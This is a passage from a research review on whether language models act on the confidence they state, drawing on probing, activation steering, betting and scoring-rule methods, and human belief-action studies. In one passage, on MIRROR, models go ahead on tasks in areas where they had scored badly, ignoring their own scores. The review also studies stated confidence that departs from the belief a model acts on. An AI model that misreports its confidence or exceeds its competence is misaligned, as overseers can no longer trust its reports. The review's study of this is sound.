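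The probe may compute part of the answer itself, since it is trained to map activations to the right answer. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by fitting an equally simple formula directly to the information in the prompt, without the language model. The formula did no better than about chance at recovering the game's equilibrium strategies or the opponent's type, so the models must have computed something useful about those. It came close to the probe's performance only for the opponent's habits, which take little more than counting to work out. The payoff comparison relies on those habits, where the evidence that the model had formed its own belief is weakest.

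Many of the lost points may also have had nothing to do with beliefs. In a sample prompt, action B gives the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, while A gives 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The payoffs in the 1,000 games were drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and if the draws were independent, one action would be better against both opposing moves in half of the games. A model that chose wrongly in one of those games misread or ignored the payoffs. The models were also biased toward the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B.

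The models would also have earned more by acting on their own reported estimates. This is stronger evidence that reports and actions are separate because it involves no trained probe. However, the prompt told the models to reply with only the letter of their action, so they could not write out a calculation, and a failure to calculate would produce the same result. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between estimates and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

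Okcu and colleagues found the opposite in their map task, where reports were more accurate than probes. An agent built on gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. When asked separately whether the cells next to it were walls, it was right in all 15 positions compared, while probes on the activations from its original decisions made errors. In three cases, the agent reported that a direction was blocked although it had chosen to move that way. The researchers picked these apparently clear examples of decoupling from known failures. The agent could also have worked out the answer from the map when asked, so its correct report doesn't prove that it had done so before it moved.

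After the agent reasoned about its move, probes recovered its position from its activations less accurately than before. Its decisions still improved, in that its actions better fit both the probes' estimates and the preferences the researchers inferred from its choices. Something other than a better estimate of its position must have improved the fit.

### Editing activations to find out whether a belief matters

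Researchers can use activation steering to test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads. They add a chosen vector to the model's activations, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the choice changes. Sobotka and colleagues steered models toward a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices closer to what they would do against an opponent who fit that belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in a poker game, the result was close to chance. The beliefs the probes found therefore had some influence on the models' choices, at least in the simpler games, but it was weak.

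Okcu and colleagues had even less success. From activations near the end of a stretch of reasoning, they could predict how settled the agent was on a move. But pushing those activations toward a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations in the final 12 pieces of text with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

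A failed edit doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. The model may keep another copy elsewhere, as in the example with u and v, or the edit may be too crude to resemble a real change of belief. A successful edit is more informative, but it shows only that the direction affects the decision, and researchers still have to establish what the direction represents.

### What a confidence report measures

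A confidence report might be nearly complete and still be a poor measure of the chance that an answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether reported confidence is more closely related to an answer's correctness or to the model's later willingness to give it.

Each model first answered a question. In a separate call, it saw its answer and rated how likely it was to be correct, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. In another call, the model saw the question and its answer, and decided whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran then calculated two AUROC scores for the rating. The first measures how well the rating separated answers the model gave from answers it withheld, and the second measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The decision-truth gap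 is the first score minus the second.

For four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the median gap was 0.13 over eight combinations of model and test. For four reasoning models on four tests, it was 0.16, and the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations. Kumaran also examined the probability that a model gave to its chosen option when it answered, with a statistical correction fitted on other questions. The median gap for this answer probability was only 0.02 in the models without reasoning. Removing the warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry" from the prompt made models abstain less, but the gap was still larger for reported confidence than for the answer probability.

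A positive gap doesn't show that reports and decisions are separate, because it can also occur when an agent always follows its stated confidence. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence for half of its answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% for the other half, of which 50% are right. With a threshold of 80%, it gives every answer it rates at 90% and withholds the rest. Its reports predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.60, so the gap is 0.40.

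Kumaran addresses this problem with a further test. The test removes from each model's ratings whatever the answer probability can predict, then checks what the remainder is related to. It also removes from the answer probability whatever the ratings can predict and checks that remainder in the same way. The table gives the median AUROC for the four models that answered without reasoning.

| Signal | Predicts the decision | Predicts correctness |
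|---|---|---|
| What is left of the rating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| What is left of the answer probability | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remainder of the rating predicts whether the model will give the answer, but not whether the answer is right. Kumaran concludes that the rating also reflects a separate readiness to commit. He argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither.

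That argument assumes that the noise doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a familiar name in a question leads a model to overestimate its chance of being right. The error raises its rating and makes it more likely to answer, but the answer is no more likely to be right. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as in the table. The test therefore can't distinguish a readiness to commit from overconfidence, where the model acts on an inflated estimate of its own correctness.

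Probe results are similar, and similarly ambiguous. Kumaran applied probes to Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Before the model had an answer, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68, so most of the signal arose after it answered. Some gap between the decision and correctness scores is expected, because the decision comes from the model's own processing, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may not know and that a probe therefore can't find in its activations.

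Kumaran's results count against the strongest version of the view, in which reports have nothing to do with decisions, because the reports predicted decisions well, and better than they predicted the truth. But AUROC doesn't depend on the level of the reports. If an agent acts whenever it is at least 80% sure but always states a number 40 points lower than the one it uses, its reports will predict its decisions perfectly, yet anyone who compared them with the 80% threshold would expect it never to act. The decoupled agent differs from a coherent one only in this mismatch between the level of its reports and the threshold, so a high AUROC can't rule it out.

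### How the question can change the answer

A report might also accurately describe the model's state when it answers the question, but not its state when it makes the decision. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this problem with ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity rather than confidence. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then removed the question and rating so that these couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

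Probes measured the same states before and after the rating question. Where the ratings and the probes were clearly related, the earlier measurement explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, and the later one explained 13.6%. The rating question shifted the typical probe score by about three standard deviations, compared with its value after an ordinary user message. A question that didn't mention feelings, and asked only about the length of the model's last response, shifted the score just as much.

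Pushing the activations along the direction for a state changed its rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But in only 9 of the 32 was a rating more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any other probe. Martorell and Bianchi found that this didn't improve as models got larger.

Ratings of happiness may work differently from ratings of confidence, because a model rating its confidence can at least re-examine its answer. The probe scores may also shift because the model is about to write a digit, without any change in a lasting state. Still, the study's findings are a problem for any experiment that asks about confidence in one prompt and observes the decision in another. A weak match between stated confidence and the decision could mean that the agent ignores its confidence, or that the question produced an estimate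 that didn't exist when the agent decided.

### Evidence that internal confidence drives decisions

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study that Kumaran also led. Its models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. The probability it assigned to its answer in the first round predicted when it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. A rise of 10 percentage points in this probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

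A correlation like this could have a common cause, so the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B:

1. They gave the model questions with the abstain option and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, where it was about to choose.
2. For each question, they took the probability of the model's best answer and subtracted the probability of abstaining.
3. Among questions that the model answered correctly, they selected 25 with a large difference and 25 with a small one, and balanced the two groups so that neither favored a particular option.
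4. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that leads from low to high confidence.
5. On 500 new questions, they added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, at several strengths.

The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when the researchers edited its activations most strongly toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when they edited them most strongly toward high confidence. No other activation-editing experiment discussed here changed decisions as much. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

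Despite its name, the direction may represent a tendency to abstain as much as a belief about being right. In the high-confidence group, the best answer had an average probability of 64% and abstaining had 12%. In the low-confidence group, the figures were 29% and 27%, so the model was close to abstaining. The division of the effect has a similar problem, because the model always picked its most probable option and so abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer. A shift of probability from abstaining to the answers is therefore almost the same thing as the change in the decision and can't independently explain it.

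The accuracy figures also suggest that this signal is only loosely tied to correctness. Under the strongest push toward low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest push toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If its answers to the first group stayed the same, it was right on about 51% of the questions it added, so the answers it had withheld were nearly as accurate as the ones it gave.

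Kumaran's later study intervened more cleanly in Gemma 4. It built a direction from the answers with the highest and lowest confidence ratings, using activations recorded before any mention of abstaining, and removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for the answer probability. Pushing the model toward low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. The opposite push had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. This result is harder to dismiss as circular because the direction came from confidence ratings rather than a choice about abstaining, though it could still represent a general readiness to commit.

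Both interventions support the claim that an internal signal related to confidence influences the decision, but neither tests the effect of the verbal report. The models gave their ratings in a separate call, and those ratings were not part of the input for the decision, so the written number could not have caused the choice. The earlier study found that verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four of its models, even after controlling for the answer probability. However, an internal signal that affects both the report and the decision would produce this correlation. Kumaran likewise doesn't claim that the report causes the decision.

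In the same study, probes recovered more information from the activations than the report or the answer probability contained. This supports the claim that reports leave something out. It is also consistent with an internal signal driving decisions, which would mean that an agent can use its confidence and still report it badly.

Models did not report their confidence in the earlier study's test of stated thresholds either, because the prompt told them to work it out without writing it down. Gemma 3's response to the threshold depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one under which it always abstained at a threshold of 100%. The test therefore shows that Gemma can follow a threshold instruction, but not that it usually does.

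### When the written number can matter

A report can influence a decision if the agent writes it first and can still see it when choosing, as in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. Models do respond to text that comes before their choice. When Sobotka and colleagues put the probe's estimate into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, although their payoffs didn't consistently improve. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favorite move was correct. The agent always switched to that move when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases. However, telling the agent which move is correct is a much stronger prompt than a probability, so a written confidence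 of 90% may have far less effect.

Editing the stated confidence would directly test whether it affects the decision. Suppose an agent states 90% and then attempts a task with a penalty of 4. The researcher reruns the decision with the 90% changed to 50%, which is below the threshold of 80%, and changes nothing else. If the agent still acts, its written confidence wasn't what made it act. If it declines, the number can affect its decisions when it appears in the text, but the agent may still decide on some other basis when nobody asks for a number.

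## Whether choices can reveal beliefs separately from preferences

Researchers may be able to infer the belief an agent acts on from its choices, without asking it to state its confidence. Economists call this revealed preference. To measure a belief, they usually offer bets and see which ones a person takes. But a choice depends on both what the person believes and what they want, and we see only the choice. Someone who turns down a bet on a horse may doubt that the horse will win, or may dislike gambling.

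The philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed this problem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The usual way to measure a person's belief was to find the worst odds at which they would bet on it. Ramsey thought this method basically sound but inexact, because extra money means less to people as they get richer, and because some people enjoy betting while others avoid it. He compared the difficulty to separating two forces that act together.

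Leonard Savage seemed to have separated beliefs from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, we can describe those preferences with one set of probabilities and one utility function. The utility function assigns a number to how much the person values each outcome. The person always prefers the bet with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities.

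### When a prize is worth more in one outcome

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) gives the example of a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win, but considers this such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on the candidate, and anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will get it wrong.

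A case that Savage discussed with the economist Robert Aumann shows how large the error can be. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation, and he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving it. If she dies, he will enjoy any sum of money half as much. A dollar paid only if she lives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a dollar paid only if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He bets as if her survival were twice as likely as her death, so under Savage's method his probability that she survives is 2/3. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would never bet on her dying, and under the method his probability that she dies would be zero.

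Offering Mr. Smith more bets of this kind wouldn't separate his beliefs from his preferences, because each choice depends on a probability multiplied by a utility. Drèze (2018) writes in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* that "only their products matter to decisions". An AI agent that bets on its own success may likewise care about succeeding as well as about the prize.

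### What the contract decisions leave open

Even if we set that problem aside, an agent's attitude to risk can hide its belief. Barkan and colleagues used the decisions on their $1 coding contracts to estimate each model's utility function u(w), the value it places on having w dollars. At its threshold, a rational model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

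where p is its stated confidence at the threshold. Utility has no natural unit, so they set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other values one step at a time.

Suppose a model accepts a bet only when it states at least an 80% chance of winning. With no profit yet, the equation becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar lowers utility four times as much as winning one raises it, which looks like strong risk aversion. If the threshold stays at 80% as the model's wealth changes, each further dollar adds a quarter as much utility as the one before, and the first nine dollars together add only about 1.33. The model would turn down a 74% chance of winning $9 against a 26% chance of losing $1, because 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 4 is slightly below zero.

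A much less peculiar agent makes the same contract decisions. It is indifferent to risk, and when it states 80%, it acts on a belief of 50%. The equation gives the wrong utilities for this agent because it uses the stated confidence in place of the acting belief. Many other combinations also fit:

| Acting belief when the model states 80% | Value of losing $1 | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −4 | Strongly averse |
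| 67% | −2 | Averse |
| 50% | −1 | Neutral |
| 40% | −0.67 | Risk-seeking |

Barkan and colleagues found positive risk aversion for every model at every level of wealth, using a standard measure that compares how quickly the utility function bends with how steeply it rises. With the simplest approximation, this measure equals 2 × (2p − 1), where p is the threshold, so a threshold of 80% gives 1.2. This is the threshold on a different scale, so it provides no further evidence of the models' attitudes to risk.

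For most models, the estimate stayed roughly constant until the model had lost more than $2, then fell. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as a weak form of prospect theory, since people tend to take more risks when they are losing. But a model that is $3 down has failed at least three more contracts than it has completed. If those failures brought its stated confidence closer to its acting belief, its threshold would also fall, even if its attitude to risk stayed the same.

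The same ambiguity affects models such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose acceptances fell far more than their stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but failure might instead have sharply lowered a model's acting belief while barely changing its stated confidence. For example, if a risk-neutral model's acting belief on a typical contract fell from 80% to 45% while its stated confidence fell from 90% to 80%, the model would stop accepting such contracts.

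### Matching a bet with a lottery

To remove the effect of risk attitude, researchers can offer the same prize for the agent's success and for a chance event with known odds. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, trace this way of defining a probability to Ramsey. For an AI agent, the procedure would be:

1. Show the agent a task and ask for its chance of success. Suppose it states 80%.
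2. Let it choose between $1 if it succeeds and $1 with a known chance r. Both options pay nothing otherwise.
3. Repeat the choice with different values of r, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation.
4. Find the value of r at which the agent switches from betting on itself to taking the lottery.

If p is the agent's acting belief, the expected utility of betting on itself minus that of the lottery is

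(p − r) × [u(w + 1) − u(w)].

The part in square brackets is positive for any agent that prefers more money to less. The agent should therefore bet on itself when p is above r and take the lottery when p is below r, however risk-averse it is.

Suppose the agent that accepted contracts only above a stated 80% switches at r = 50%. Its report is then higher than the belief it acts on, and it treated the contracts as a risk-neutral agent would. If it switches at 80% instead, it acts on the probability it reports, so its caution over the contracts must come from risk aversion or something else in the situation, such as the prompt's instruction to be judicious. A switch at 65% would suggest a mixture of inflated reporting and caution.

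We can't tell from the switching point whether the belief is accurate, so we still have to compare the switching point with the success rate. In the running example, the overconfident agent states 90% and the decoupled agent states 50%, but both would switch at 90% and both succeed half the time.

In 2009, the economist Edi Karni described a version with a single question. The agent names the lowest r at which it would take the lottery, and the experimenter draws r at random. This closely resembles the selling procedure that many of Cason and Plott's subjects got wrong, so a series of plain choices is probably safer. Ackerman's Delegate Game is close to such a series, with the teammate's accuracy in place of r.

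### What matching still assumes

Matching the prizes doesn't help if one option includes something else that the agent values. The attempt-seeking agent in the running example values an attempt at 2 points. If it attempts the task only when it bets on itself, that option is worth 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5 points, more than a certain prize of 1 point. It would never switch, and we would wrongly conclude that it was sure of success. If it makes the attempt either way, the 2 points count on both sides, so it switches at 50%.

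This fix doesn't solve Mr. Smith's problem. If an agent has an acting belief of 50% and values the prize half as much after a failure, betting on itself is worth 0.5. The lottery is worth r × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75r, so the agent switches at r = 67%. To check for this, researchers could tell the agent that a fair coin will decide whether its work counts as a success, and let it choose which outcome pays the prize. An agent that clearly prefers to be paid after a success values the prize more in that case. But this check works only if the agent accepts an artificial situation. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in a similar way.

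People may also prefer to bet on their own knowledge. Heath and Tversky had 55 students answer questions with four options each and rate their confidence in each answer from 25% to 100%. The students then chose between betting that their answer was right and playing a lottery whose chance of winning equaled their stated confidence. If the ratings matched their beliefs and only the money mattered, they would have been indifferent. But they tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and to bet on themselves when it was higher. The lottery offered better odds on average, because among the students who played for money, average confidence was 60% but only 47% of the answers were right.

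Heath and Tversky explain the pattern by credit and blame. When people know a subject, they can take credit for winning and call a loss bad luck, but when they know little, they get no credit for a lucky guess. An agent that learned this habit from human text would switch too late on tasks where it believed it was competent and too early on others. The students' ratings might also have been less extreme than their beliefs, which would produce the same choices.

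On half of the questions, the alternatives were a bet that the answer was wrong and a lottery with the remaining probability. Bets in both directions can help separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose an agent switches at 85% when it bets on its success and at 25% when it bets on its failure. The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 110%. If a liking for such bets raises both switching points equally, it accounts for 5 points of each, and the agent is acting on an 80% belief that it succeeded. The agent has to finish its work before it chooses, because otherwise it could win the bet on failure by failing on purpose.

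In an older experiment that Heath and Tversky describe, people won only if they hit a target with a dart and a roulette wheel stopped on a marked section. They could make one part easier and the other harder without changing their overall chance of winning. In 87% of choices, they preferred to rely more on the dart and less on the wheel. They may have liked relying on skill, but they may also have overestimated their aim, because they knew the wheel's odds and had to guess their chance of hitting the target.

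A dislike of unclear odds has the opposite effect. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, people prefer betting on a box with 50 red and 50 green balls to betting on a box with an unknown mix, even though they have no reason to favor either color. An agent with this dislike would take the lottery too early, because it knows r exactly but can only guess its own chance of success. Experiments by Moore and coauthors (2010) found that competence and unclear odds have independent effects, so we can't tell in advance which way a switching point will be off.

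### When betting on oneself shows overconfidence

A person who bets on their own skill may simply have good evidence of it. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, consider a population in which a third of drivers never have an accident, a third have a 40% chance of one in a given period, and a third have an 80% chance. After that period, 60% of drivers have had no accident, and each of them can correctly conclude that they have a 5 in 9 chance of being in the best third. So 60% of drivers can rate themselves above average without making a mistake.

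To test whether people really overrate themselves, researchers had 129 people choose between bets with the same prize before a quiz. In one choice, a subject could win $10 either by scoring in the top half of test-takers or by drawing a blue chip from a bag that gave a 60% chance. Only half of all test-takers can finish in the top half, so if their beliefs are sound, at most 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% of them can believe they have at least a 60% chance of doing so. If a larger share chose the quiz, that would show that some were too confident.

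The 2013 paper reports overconfidence, though not in every test. In an earlier experiment, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) could not reject the view that their subjects were rational. In the published version, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) conclude that the data don't fit rational people "who care only about money". That condition matters because people who enjoy backing themselves could choose the quiz without overestimating their scores.

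The same arithmetic works for one agent and many tasks. Suppose an agent prefers betting on itself to an 80% lottery on 70% of its tasks. If its beliefs were sound, it would succeed on at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all tasks. If it succeeds on only 50% of all tasks, we can conclude, without asking it for any probabilities, that it is overconfident or has some other reason to bet on itself.

### Paying for accurate reports

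Researchers can also ask for a probability directly and reward the agent for an accurate answer. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which an agent expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. For example, an agent that reports q might earn 1 − (1 − q)² points if it succeeds and 1 − q² if it fails. If its belief is p, its expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

The agent can affect only the last term, which is smallest when q = p. With a belief of 50%, it expects 0.75 points if it reports 50% and 0.66 if it reports 80%.

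This reasoning assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. A report of 50% earns 0.75 points whether the agent succeeds or fails, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to move its report toward 50%. To avoid this, the researcher can convert the points into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that 0.75 points gives a 75% chance. As in the matching lottery, the agent then does best by maximizing its chance of winning the prize, whatever its attitude to risk.

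David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested this version on people in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Explaining the incentive made the subjects' reports less truthful, and the errors tended toward the middle of the scale. When subjects chose directly from the pairs of chances that the rule offers, most didn't pick the pair that was best in theory.

Part of the reason may be that a false report barely lowers the chance of winning the prize. An agent that believes it has an 80% chance of success and reports 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if it succeeds and a 36% chance if it fails. If it reports 70%, these chances become 91% and 51%. Its overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%, and the more even pair may look safer. Explanations improved play in Zhu and colleagues' auctions, so they can help as well as harm. Researchers could test a scoring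 rule on a model by stating a probability in the prompt and asking the model to report it back, with and without the description of the payments. The model would have nothing to estimate, so any error would come from the rule.

### Five ways to measure a model's confidence

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, measured the confidence of 16 models through several kinds of behavior. MIRROR is a set of tests built around 5,000 questions from eight areas, such as arithmetic and social reasoning. Each model answered the same questions in five formats, or "channels", each time in a new conversation. The payoffs determine what a risk-neutral model should do:

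| Channel | What the model can do | Best policy if the model is risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Wager | Answer and stake 1 to 10 points, which it wins if right and loses if wrong | Stake 10 above a 50% chance and 1 below it |
| Opt-out | Answer for 3 points if right and −1 if wrong, or skip for 1 point | Answer above a 50% chance |
| Difficulty | Take a hard question for 5 points or −3, or an easy one for 1 point or 0 | Take the hard one above a 50% chance, if sure of the easy one |
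| Tools | Answer alone, or use a calculator, a search engine or an expert | None, because the prompt sets no payoffs |
| Free answer | Answer in its own words, while the researcher counts hedges and length | None |

A wager of s points has an expected value of s × (2p − 1), where p is the model's probability of being right, so a risk-neutral model should bet either the maximum or the minimum rather than match its stake to its confidence. A stake of 7 might reflect risk aversion, or the model might have treated the bet as a rating out of ten. Wang acknowledges that the rule isn't strictly proper, but calculates a calibration error from the stakes as if they were probabilities. A model that was 60% sure and bet all 10 points to maximize its expected score would therefore be counted as completely certain.

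If all five channels measured a single belief well, they would largely agree about which questions a model found hard. Wang averaged the rank correlations between every pair of channels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Among the eight models with enough data, this average ranged from 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1 to −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six of the eight were below 0.12. These models may have no stable confidence that guides all five kinds of behavior. But whether a model chooses a question also depends on the alternative, and whether it uses a tool depends on what it thinks the tool costs, so even a stable belief might produce weak agreement.

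Another MIRROR experiment gave models tasks in areas where they had scored badly. The models went ahead without help and failed on 60.0% of these tasks. When they saw their own past scores, the figure was 60.5%. Adding an instruction on how to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%, and an outside program that enforced limits based on the scores lowered it to 14.3%. Wang concludes that models don't act on what they know about themselves. If they took the scores as their chances of success, the result counts against misjudged ability as the main cause. But they may have gone ahead because they preferred attempting a task to handing it over, a preference the experiment didn't measure. The program lowers the failure figure partly by design, since it takes tasks in weak areas away from the model. Of the tasks it handed over, 38.7% didn't need to be.

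### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

The methods so far assume that an agent has settled preferences, even if we don't know them. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Someone might choose an 80% chance of $5 over a 20% chance of $20, yet ask for more money to give up the second gamble. Tversky observed in a research report that a large body of evidence shows people respond differently when asked in ways that should be equivalent.

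Language models show the same reversal. In an experiment with 28 such pairs of gambles, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 each chose between the gambles in one conversation and named selling prices in others. The choices and prices ranked the gambles in opposite orders 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Most of the disagreements at the highest settings (25.4 of the 30.7 percentage points) went in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

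Answers from separate conversations can disagree by chance. But if a model chooses the likely prize 80% of the time and prices it higher only 35% of the time, its choices and prices must disagree in at least 45% of cases, however we pair them. Across the four models, this minimum disagreement was 27.1% at the highest reasoning settings, so random variation explains little of the result.

The prompts stated all the odds, so the models' confidence in themselves did not affect their answers. If a researcher estimates a model's attitude to risk from its prices and uses that estimate to interpret its choices, any difference between the risk attitudes reflected in its prices and its choices will distort the inferred belief. This problem affects a matching lottery less because both options offer the same prize, so the one with the higher chance of winning is better. The four models rarely contradicted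 themselves on pairs where one gamble was clearly better.

### Whether points are incentives for a model

Heath and Tversky's paid students earned about $8.50 each. A model in these experiments receives only a sentence promising points or dollars that it can't spend, so the promise may not be an incentive at all.

Promised points can change what models do. In MIRROR, three models answered 70.7% of questions correctly when they staked points and 60.6% when they rated their confidence in the same layout. The two figures come from partly different sets of questions, and the word "bet" may have prompted more care by itself. Wang treats the higher accuracy under wagering as a sign of overconfidence, but doing better when points are at stake doesn't show that an agent overestimated anything. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues' models followed the scores they were shown,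 but the models in RiskEval hardly reacted to the penalty.

A model trained to follow instructions might aim for a high score without valuing points, simply because the payoff indicates what the user wants. Its risk aversion in the contract experiment would then be the caution it associates with a careful contractor, and might disappear if the prompt described a professional gambler. An estimated utility function would describe the model's behavior under one prompt, and researchers would have to vary the role to find out whether it holds across roles.

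The matching lottery requires only that, within the prompt, the model prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. Researchers can check this by offering the model a choice between a 90% and a 60% chance of the prize. They can also have it choose between a certain prize and a bet on its own success. A model that regularly takes the bet is choosing for some reason other than its chance of getting the prize. If the share of lotteries the model takes barely changes as r rises from 10% to 90%, researchers have no switching point from which to infer an acting belief.

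## Whether decisions follow stated confidence

Researchers can ask for a probability, observe a choice, and check whether the choice makes sense given the probability, so they don't have to infer beliefs from choices alone. Economists ran these consistency tests on people first, with mixed results.

### People and the beliefs they state

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a game 60 times in fixed pairs. Each player chose Green or Red. One player in each pair earned 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 if they chose differently. If this player thinks the opponent will choose Green with probability p, Green is worth 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p points on average, and Red is worth 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p. Green is therefore better whenever p is above 40%.

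Before every choice, the students wrote down their probabilities, and they earned more for accurate ones under a scoring rule. Of their 1,680 choices, 1,272 (76%) were best responses, meaning they had the highest expected payoff given the stated probabilities. Random choices would have been best responses 50% of the time.

The students' beliefs weren't especially accurate. They would have earned slightly more from the scoring rule by reporting how often their opponent had chosen each color so far. But their choices fit that record only about 55% of the time, so they seem to have acted on their own predictions. Nyarko and Schotter also consider whether players chose a color for some other reason and then stated a belief to justify it. If that reason had been the opponent's record, the choices would have fit the record more often. But a player who followed a hunch and then wrote down a probability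 to match it would still make choices that fit the stated belief.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less agreement. Their subjects played 14 different games with three actions per player, and in almost half of them did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. The stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than the actions did. For instance, a subject might expect the opponent to anticipate an obvious move, then make that move anyway. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker conclude that people see a game differently when they predict an opponent's action than when they choose their own.

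The raw percentages exaggerate some of the differences between studies, because guessing produces more best responses when there are fewer actions. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists earlier studies in which between 52% and 89% of choices were best responses. The 89% comes from games with two actions, where guessing gives 50%. The 52% comes from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, where guessing gives 33%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 100, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects score 28 and Nyarko and Schotter's students score 51. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) reports 67.2% best responses in simpler games with three actions, which is also a score of 51. The difficulty of the game therefore seems to matter more than the number of actions.

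People often fail to choose the best response even when they are made to deliberate first. *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (2019) reports an experiment that structured players' deliberation before they chose, yet only just over half of their choices were best responses. The paper also reports that allowing for risk aversion made little difference.

Wolff and Folli suggest that people make a fresh estimate each time they need one, so their choices can conflict with their stated beliefs even when they don't ignore those beliefs. A person asked about a football match might put their team's chance of winning at 60% now and at 33% on the way home, without having learned anything new. Suppose an agent's estimate is 70% half the time and 90% the other half, and the decision threshold is 80%. If it makes separate estimates for its report and its choice, they will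 fall on opposite sides of the threshold half the time, even though it always acts on an honest estimate.

To test this idea, Wolff and Folli had people choose one of four boxes and paid them if an earlier participant had chosen a different one. In one version, people stated the probability that the earlier participant had chosen each box. They did this twice, seven seconds apart, and often gave different answers. Those who were more uncertain also acted against their stated beliefs more often, even after the researchers accounted for how little some of these mistakes cost.

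### Bets against a model's own forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. A model gave its forecast in one conversation, and in a separate one it saw a market price for the same event and had to bet some of an imaginary $100.

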